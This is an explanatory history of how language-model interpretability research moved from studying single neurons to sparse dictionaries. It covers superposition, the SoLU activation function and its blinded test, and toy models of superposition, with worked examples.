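# How language-model interpretability moved from neurons to sparse dictionaries, 2022–2023

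## Neurons as the unit of analysis before 2022

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. They use the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network to work out how it turns an input into an output. To do this, they need a unit of analysis, a part of the network that is small enough to study by itself and that means something. For years they usually chose the single neuron. Between June 2022 and October 2023, researchers who worked on language models largely replaced neurons with directions, which are combinations of many neurons. They found these directions with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. Most of the ideas behind the change were older than 2022, and several came from outside the study of language models.

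### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. They alternate with MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which treat each token separately, in two steps:

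h = σ(Wx)

x_new = x + Vh

Here x is the residual stream vector, W and V are matrices of learned weights, and σ is the nonlinear activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector h, which typically has four times as many coordinates as x.

Researchers say that the MLP layer has a privileged basis because its activation function acts along particular axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis because only linear operations act on it. One could rotate every vector in it, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Rotating the hidden vector h would generally change the model's behavior, because the activation function gives different results in rotated coordinates. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1)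 is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a sentence in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that nobody can understand a space of thousands of dimensions by exploring it, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that the only way forward is to split it into features that can be understood separately. A privileged basis makes it plausible, though not certain, that features line up with neurons. This gave researchers hope, because they could then use the list of neurons as the list of features.

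### Curve detectors, and a neuron for cats and cars

The best evidence that single neurons could be understood came from image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Their central claim was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. In practice they mostly discussed single neurons, and after what they described as thousands of hours studying them, they believed the typical neuron was understandable.

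Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves. The photographs that excited a neuron most contained curves at the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated such a photograph, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also inferred a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights, then set all the weights by hand to follow it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is much stronger evidence than a few striking examples, though they conceded that something else might occasionally activate the neurons.

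Other neurons in the same network responded to several unrelated properties. The best-known, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against a subtle visual property that they all share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to one property is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret them individually.

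InceptionV1 also contains a clue to where polysemantic neurons come from. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no pure car detector. The car signal is instead spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The network had a clean feature and then mixed it with others. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition. They hoped either to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features, or to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. Anthropic later tried both, starting with the second.

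### Why attention gave way and the MLP layers did not

Language researchers also studied single neurons. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and colleagues, who scored every neuron in the language model BERT by its contribution to predicting a given fact. But neurons in language models seemed to match single concepts less neatly than those in image classifiers. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

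Anthropic's first large paper on transformers went around the problem. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers, and no MLP layers at all. An attention head, the working part of an attention layer, decides how much each token should draw on each earlier one and then copies information across through a fixed matrix. Once those attention weights are given, everything else in the model is matrix multiplication, so the whole computation can be multiplied out into a sum. For a one-layer model, the scores for the next token at position i are

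U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U Mₕ E tⱼ

where tⱼ is the token at position j, E and U are the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, Aₕ(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from position i to position j, and Mₕ is the matrix through which the head copies. Each product U Mₕ E is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone can read such a table, because both of its ends are words. What the vectors in between stand for never comes up.

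Using this method, researchers found induction heads in two-layer models. These heads search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Researchers also found similar heads in large models.

This method does not work on an MLP layer, because the activation function sits between the two weight matrices and prevents them from being multiplied into one. Any path from input tokens to output tokens through the layer must then pass through the hidden vector, so researchers have to work out what its coordinates encode. The 2022 Anthropic paper compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables, whose contents a reader must know to understand the code.

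The 2021 paper calls the lack of progress in understanding MLP layers a major weakness. These layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so less than a third of the parameters could be understood without them. The paper reports one exception, neurons about five per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that, "despite significant effort," they had still made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model.

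### The superposition hypothesis

Their explanation, which the car detector had already suggested, was that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The drawback is interference. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.1 between them, then one feature active at strength 1 adds a false 0.1 to the readout of the other. This does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Polysemantic neurons would result, since each neuron contributes to the directions of many features.

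The word "superposition" had an earlier use, in work on word embeddings, which give every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what becomes of a word such as "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. They proposed that

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃) + …

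where the vectors on the right are those that the senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence by hand. Under their statistical model of text, each coefficient equals that sense's share of the word's occurrences. To test this they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With a thousand merged pairs the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for GloVe, a standard set of embeddings; with 30,000 pairs it was 0.77. Gabriel Goh, later one of the *Zoom In* authors, carried a similar idea over to the internal vectors of neural networks in his 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector*. The two cases differ in one respect that matters later. The vector for "tie" contains all its senses all the time, whereas a layer's activation vector changes with every input and should contain only the features present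 in that input.

In mid-2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that people in their field treated the superposition hypothesis as the default because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, though there was little evidence for it. One alternative was that neurons that seem to mix unrelated features actually track real features that humans find hard to understand. Another was that features fail to align with the neuron axes by chance. The privileged basis in MLP layers even counts somewhat against superposition there, since it encourages features to align with single neurons. A formal account, with small models in which researchers could observe superposition arise, came only in September 2022. But it was already clear that if the hypothesis holds, no choice of axes will make the activations interpretable, because there are more features than axes.

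### An illusion in BERT

Another warning concerned the evidence used to interpret neurons. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron, and still do, by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this method to four datasets. For coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer, they found different patterns in different datasets, and most readers would have found any one of these patterns convincing by itself. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

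The researchers then had annotators judge sets of ten sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single neurons, against 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and a neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Both annotators also saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions, about the same rate as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mostly to geometry. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region of BERT's space, and similar sentences cluster within each region, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction fall in some coherent cluster. The researchers found only a few directions with a stable meaning. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron's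 axis in 23 to 30 per cent of cases within any single corpus, but in only 1.9 per cent of cases did it do so in all four.

This is less clearly evidence against MLP neurons than later citations tend to imply. The "neurons" here are coordinates of BERT's final output vector for a whole sentence. That vector belongs to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so one should expect roughly a tie between neurons and random directions. The more durable lesson is that top examples from one corpus are weak evidence for what a neuron or a direction means.

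### Dictionary learning before 2022

If activations are sums of a few feature directions out of a large stock, the natural response is to try to recover the stock. Dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding, does this. Given many vectors x, it seeks a fixed set of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ such that for each vector

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant offset (older papers leave it out) and the coefficients fᵢ are specific to x and nearly all zero. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds the number of dimensions of x. An overcomplete set of directions can express any one vector in infinitely many ways, so the equation by itself determines nothing. Two further demands narrow it down: each vector may use only a few directions, and all the vectors must share the same dictionary. Arora and colleagues explain the second with "tie" again. Nothing in that single vector singles out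 the garment sense, but a direction for clothing helps to reconstruct "shoe" and "jacket" as well, and so earns its place. The algorithm usually alternates, solving for the coefficients with the directions held fixed and then adjusting the directions. The sparse autoencoder, which enters the story in late 2022, replaces the first of these steps with a single pass through a small network.

Sparse coding came from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field published on it in 1997. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied it to word embeddings in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). They expanded GloVe vectors from 300 dimensions to 3,000 and kept few coefficients nonzero with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For the average word, 91 per cent of the new dimensions were zero. To test whether people could interpret these dimensions,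 they showed judges four words that scored high on one dimension and a fifth that did not belong. The judges picked out the fifth word 57 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. Arora and colleagues described the senses of all words with about 2,000 shared directions, which they called atoms of discourse. By 2018, Subramanian and colleagues had trained a form of sparse autoencoder on word embeddings in *SPINE*.

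In March 2021, Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, with non-negative coefficients and an L1 penalty. They reported that the 768 individual coordinates had no meaning that a reader could recognise, but many of the dictionary's directions, which they called "transformer factors", did. One factor came to respond to "left" as a verb. At layer 4, its activation alone separated the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, about the same as a version of BERT fine-tuned for tagging parts of speech. Another factor came to respond to measurements with a conversion in brackets. None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that description at layers 4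 and 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. The training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

Much of this rests on top examples, a kind of evidence that Bolukbasi and colleagues questioned a month later. Yun and colleagues also checked the "left" factor against a separate hand-annotated corpus, and they wrote test sentences for a factor that responds to strings of adjectives. Its activation was 9.5 on the original sentence, 8.2 when they swapped in negative adjectives, and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

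Dictionary learning, the technique that came to dominate in 2023, had been applied to a transformer by early 2021, but its early uses were modest. Faruqui and colleagues wanted better inputs for language-processing programs, and Yun and colleagues offered a visualization tool to supplement existing tests of linguistic knowledge. Nobody was yet using a dictionary to identify the variables of a network's computation, the units in which an MLP layer could be read. Before turning to dictionaries, Anthropic tried changing the activation function, because in June 2022 Elhage and colleagues judged that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than dealing with it afterwards.

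## June 2022: an activation function designed to make neurons interpretable

Changing the activation function was an unusual way to try to make neurons interpretable. Engineers usually choose one to make training more stable or predictions more accurate, and nothing in a standard MLP layer is meant to keep features on separate neurons. But Elhage and colleagues pointed out that interpretability researchers can also design the models they reverse engineer. The team's decision to try to avoid superposition during training was based on intuition.

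The superposition hypothesis gave Elhage and colleagues a reason to worry about that bet. If a network mixes features because the extra features help it predict text, a network that can't mix them should predict less well. A large loss of accuracy would make the method useless. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and they doubted that companies would spend millions more to end up with the same performance. They noted that interpretability is easy if performance doesn't matter, since one could always replace the network with a linear regression. So they looked for changes that might reduce polysemanticity, then checked whether the changes hurt performance.

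### How SoLU works

Many transformers used, and still use, an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each neuron passes on a fraction of its input, and that fraction depends only on the input itself. The new function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

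or, for neuron i,

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax divides a total of 1 among all the neurons in the layer, and a neuron's share grows exponentially with its input. A neuron with a large input therefore shrinks the outputs of all the others, an effect known in neuroscience as lateral inhibition. Elhage and colleagues illustrated it with layers of four neurons:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

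SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In the first example, each neuron at 4 takes nearly half of the total and each neuron at 1 takes about two per cent, so the small values nearly disappear. The other two examples matter more for superposition, because a feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is shorter than (4, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0) and also shrinks to a quarter. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, a feature spread evenly over all of them would shrink by a factor of thousands. Training should then favour networks that give each important feature its own neuron.

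### Performance lost and recovered

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models that used it predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. They added it on the hunch that the activations were badly scaled and that this was making training harder. It restored the lost performance, and the neurons still looked more interpretable than usual. Most of their experiments therefore used the combination

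f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

although the activations they tried to interpret were those between the two steps, after the SoLU and before the LayerNorm.

They trained pairs of models, with and without this change, ranging from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They converted differences in prediction error into differences in size. A SoLU model that matched an ordinary model twice as large would score 2×. All the SoLU models scored between 0.95× and 1.05×, and the largest scored 1.01×. The pairs also did about equally well on seven standard tests, except that SoLU did better at arithmetic and the ordinary models did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because the team reused the ordinary models' training settings without tuning them for SoLU. Training with SoLU took less than one per cent longer.

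### The blinded test

It was harder to show that the neurons had become more interpretable. Explaining what the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do had taken two papers and seven lines of evidence, and nobody could repeat that for hundreds of neurons. Elhage and colleagues settled for checking whether people could see a plausible interpretation of a neuron at first glance.

At each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), the researchers drew 60 neurons at random from the SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart. Three members of the team judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. Judges saw about 20 passages in which each neuron fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation, and had one to two minutes to find a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at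 least 80 per cent of its strongest firings.

In the models with up to 40 layers, judges found about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons. The gap was similar at all four of these sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At 64 layers the gap shrank, with 42 per cent for SoLU and 33 per cent for the ordinary model. With 60 neurons judged from each model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit was smaller at this size. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't recognise in two minutes, or that something about depth or the course of training weakens SoLU's effect. The result was discouraging either way, because the method was meant to make the largest models interpretable.

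The team also trained a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the other two models, so the LayerNorm may have accounted for part of the gain. The halfway figure is rough because it comes from one model and 60 neurons.

The three judges disagreed about the ordinary neurons. Two found about 40 per cent of them interpretable and the third only about 20 per cent, while all three accepted about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. When they compared notes after the unblinding, they found that the third judge had been less willing to ignore small activations. The test was also limited because the judges saw only passages in which the neuron fired, so a neuron that responded to only some mentions of music could pass as a music neuron. A judge could also miss a simple pattern for lack of time.

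### What the neurons responded to

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, and others on the team also explored the SoLU models freely. They did not systematically compare them with ordinary models in this part of the work, but they reported that, before SoLU, they had been unable to find most of the neurons they found this way.

The best-supported example is a neuron in the one-layer model that seemed to fire on base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. In this model, a neuron's output goes straight into the scores for the next token, apart from some rescaling, so researchers can multiply its output weights by the matrix that produces those scores to see which tokens it promotes. The base64 neuron's weights raised the scores of odd mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. The text that activates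 the neuron and its output weights are separate evidence, and together they give a complete rule: if the current text is base64, the next token probably is too. Other neurons in the same model fired on text in capitals, or on a number followed by a comma.

Larger models had different kinds of neurons at different depths. Near the input, many neurons assembled tokens into words and meanings. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trend|ing". Three others fired on the token "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fired on the English verb. Others distinguished between the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and web pages. Elhage and colleagues called this "de-tokenization". It was the most valuable part of the exploration, because they had previously made almost no progress on the early MLP layers.

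Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties. One fired on numbers, written as digits or words, but only when they gave a number of people. Near the output, neurons turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, helping to write "st|rag|glers". Another helped to write "n|app|ies".

The team also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. Researchers later saw something similar in sparse dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues made all these interpretations quickly and said that, apart from a few cases, they weren't very confident in them.

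### How LayerNorm lets spread-out features back in

By the time they published, the team had come to suspect that the LayerNorm had restored performance partly by restoring superposition. An example of how this works needs a different vector from the one above, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean and would turn (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) into zeros. Suppose one feature has the direction (4, 0, 0, 0), on a single neuron, and another has the direction (1, −1, 1, −1), spread over all four.

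| Features present | Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| Spread-out feature | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| Both | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | 4.9 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

After the SoLU, the spread-out feature is only a sixth as long as the single-neuron feature, and a researcher looking at these activations would probably dismiss it as noise. But leaving aside the learned scaling that usually follows, LayerNorm gives any vector of four coordinates a length of 2, however short it was, provided the coordinates aren't all equal. The next layer therefore receives the spread-out feature exactly as it was before the SoLU.

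The last row shows that this workaround largely fails when both features are present. The single-neuron feature takes nearly all of the softmax, so the spread-out feature almost disappears from the final vector. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features: those aligned with neurons, which dominate whenever they occur, and the others, which have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

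The algebra leads to an even stranger conclusion. Since LayerNorm removes any overall scale, the denominator of the softmax cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network in which each neuron independently computed x · exp(x) would behave identically. Dividing by the softmax total changes only the values that researchers see between the two steps, but this affects which inputs rank as a neuron's strongest. The total is relatively large when an input spreads its activation over many neurons, which tends to lower that input's rank. Judges in the blinded test saw only high-ranking passages.

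To look for hidden features, the team examined inputs across a range of activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, they found many more unrelated inputs after the LayerNorm, especially at low activations. One author then checked a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly as adjectives for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, the examples taken after the LayerNorm were much more likely not to fit. He checked only one neuron and knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm, but the effect was large enough that the team believed it.

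This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand a whole layer. A SoLU model has a set of interpretable neurons, but the features missing from that set may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues warned that researchers could wrongly believe they had understood everything. They still thought SoLU was an improvement, because it had helped them find many features that they couldn't find before.

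### What the result says about superposition

Elhage and colleagues also used this problem to argue for the superposition hypothesis. When they discouraged the model from spreading features over neurons, performance fell by as much as if it had lost a third or half of its parameters. When the LayerNorm made spreading possible again, performance returned. This would be expected if networks rely on superposition. There is no particular reason to expect it under the two rival explanations, that mixed neurons track real features unfamiliar to humans or that features fail to line up with individual neurons only by chance. They called the result the first real evidence for preferring superposition, "albeit circumstantial".

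LayerNorm also keeps activations at a sensible scale, which is why the team originally added it. This matters a great deal with SoLU, which can shrink a layer's output by a factor of thousands, so some of the recovery could have come from easier training alone. The team was right to claim only that superposition accounted for at least part of it.

In a note added to the paper later, they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the blinded test. The judges saw only strong activations, which show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons that passed would tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers start to design models so that the strong activations look clean. SoLU does almost exactly that, because it leaves large activations on single neurons and pushes everything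 else into the low range, which the judges didn't examine. The improvement from 35 to 60 per cent on this test could therefore have come with little or no reduction in superposition.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned in 2021 that top examples from one corpus can mislead. The new difficulty concerns how strongly the neuron fires, so it would remain even with the model's own training data. In the same note, Elhage and colleagues advised against using top activations to choose between architectures, and pointed to their later dictionary work, which examined the whole range of activations.

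### SoLU models since 2022

SoLU has stayed a research tool. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the paper while at Anthropic, trained a series of small SoLU and GeLU models and built Neuroscope, a website that shows the 20 passages on which each neuron activates most strongly. Other researchers used these models because they were small and their neurons were supposed to be easy to interpret.

In *Neuron to Graph*, for example, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer to test a program that describes neurons automatically. For each neuron, the program takes ten of its top passages and cuts each one down to the shortest context that keeps at least half the activation. It then finds which of the remaining tokens matter, tries likely substitutes for them, and combines the results into a graph of token sequences. The graph is used to predict when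 the neuron will fire in ten other top passages. The predictions had an average F1 score of 0.68 in the first layer but only 0.37 in the last, where neurons depend on longer contexts and more abstract patterns. Even this model had polysemantic neurons. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase. Because the test passages were also top examples, the scores don't measure how well the graphs predict weak activations.

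Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used Nanda's models to test whether SoLU has a drawback that ordinary performance measures miss. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, trained a single linear map to connect them, and measured how well the hybrid predicted text. Hybrids that began as SoLU models and ended as GeLU models did worse than the reverse at every layer they tried, in both three-layer and four-layer models. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that a GeLU model may carry useful information that a SoLU model lacks. That would fit with a partial loss of superposition. But the models had at most 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues said the result might not extend to much larger ones.

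The 2022 paper's broader claim, that architecture affects how readable neurons are, has some independent support. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored better on models trained with different activation functions. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an unplanned comparison in OPT, a family of models that differ mainly in size. The 350-million-parameter model applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP layers instead of before. It was also the only one with no dead neurons (neurons that never fire), and its neurons fired on a much wider range of phrases. However, one model isn't enough to establish that the placement of LayerNorm was the cause.

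SoLU itself didn't spread. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls SoLU transformers uncommon and counts this as a limitation of the graph method. By 2023, Anthropic had moved on from training-time remedies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, concludes that constraining one part of a network may just make it compress features elsewhere, and that researchers should constrain the whole network instead.

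*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) takes this approach by training models in which most weights are zero. At the same prediction error, the part of the network that performs a given task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model. But such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, a drawback that Elhage and colleagues had considered prohibitive. The paper therefore also tries to couple a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that researchers can study the sparse model instead.

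## September 2022: toy models that store more features than dimensions

The SoLU results suggested that networks lose accuracy when they can't use superposition, but nobody had clearly shown a network using it. This is hard to show in a real language model because nobody knows in advance what its features are. Three months after the SoLU paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, instead trained very small networks on synthetic data. They had made up the features in the data themselves, so they could see from the weights how a network had stored each one.

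### The model

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, one for each feature. It represents the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each feature has a sparsity S, the probability that it is absent and its number is 0. When the feature is present, its number is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much errors on it count. In the basic experiments, features occur independently and all have the same sparsity.

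The network squeezes the n numbers into a hidden vector h with only m coordinates, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Training minimises the weighted squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. To recover the feature, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ. The diagonal entries of WᵀW therefore show how strongly the network stores each feature, and the off-diagonal entries show how much each pair of features interfere with each other.

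As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model, which is identical except that it has no ReLU:

x′ = WᵀWx + b

Neither model applies an activation function to h, so h has no privileged basis. In this respect, h is more like the residual stream than an MLP layer.

### What happens as features become rarer

In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and ignored the other 15, regardless of sparsity. When every feature was always present, the ReLU model did the same. But as the features became rarer, it began to store more of them. The less important features started sharing dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important ones still had a dimension each. At high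 sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

With five features and two dimensions, the whole solution can be drawn on a plane. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

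The ReLU makes this possible. For the linear model, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never gains more than it costs. With a ReLU, the second sum changes. If feature i alone is present, at strength 1, its false signal in the readout of feature j costs

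Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

which is zero if the two directions point away from each other and the bias is zero. Opposite pairs therefore interfere for free. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for example, each feature has an overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, and the trained networks did learn slightly negative biases, with longer vectors to compensate. This argument covers only inputs with a single feature present, but when features are rare enough, nearly all inputs contain one feature or none.

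### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. This arithmetic uses the paper's model but is not from the paper. Two equally important features, A and B, share one hidden dimension with weights +1 and −1 and zero biases. Each is present with probability p = 1 − S. The hidden value is A minus B, and the network reconstructs A from a positive value and B from a negative value.

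| Features present | x | h | x′ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| Only B | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.5 |

The network makes errors only when both features are present. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the squared error is twice the square of that value. For two random values between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so

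expected loss from sharing = p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

The alternative is to store A perfectly and always output B's average value, p/2. The loss is then the variance of B:

expected loss from storing one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and about 0.031, nine times as much, with only one feature stored. Sharing causes errors only when the features coincide, which happens in one input out of a hundred, while ignoring B causes an error every time B appears.

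Without the ReLU, a value of 0.8 for feature A would produce an output of −0.8 for B. Even with the best biases, the loss from sharing would be 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss from storing only one feature, no matter how rare the features are.

### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the results with a calculation that allowed only three solutions: storing the first feature, storing the second, or storing both in opposite directions.

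Both the calculation and the experiment showed separate regions with fairly sharp boundaries between them. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice, but the term means only that the best solution changes abruptly. In the worked example, the two loss formulas cross at p = 4/7. The better solution has weights 1 and 0 just above that point, and 1 and −1 just below it.

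Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and published his results as a comment on the paper. He found that some boundaries are gradual, with the best weights moving smoothly from one solution to another, which explains a blurry area in the experimental results. He also found a solution that the original calculation had left out. When both features are common and important, the best network gives both a weight of about 0.7 and recovers only their average. In the worked example, averaging gives exactly the same loss as storing one feature with the best bias, so the 4/7 threshold doesn't change.

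### Pentagons and tetrahedra

To study larger numbers of features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, which they call its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction, including feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

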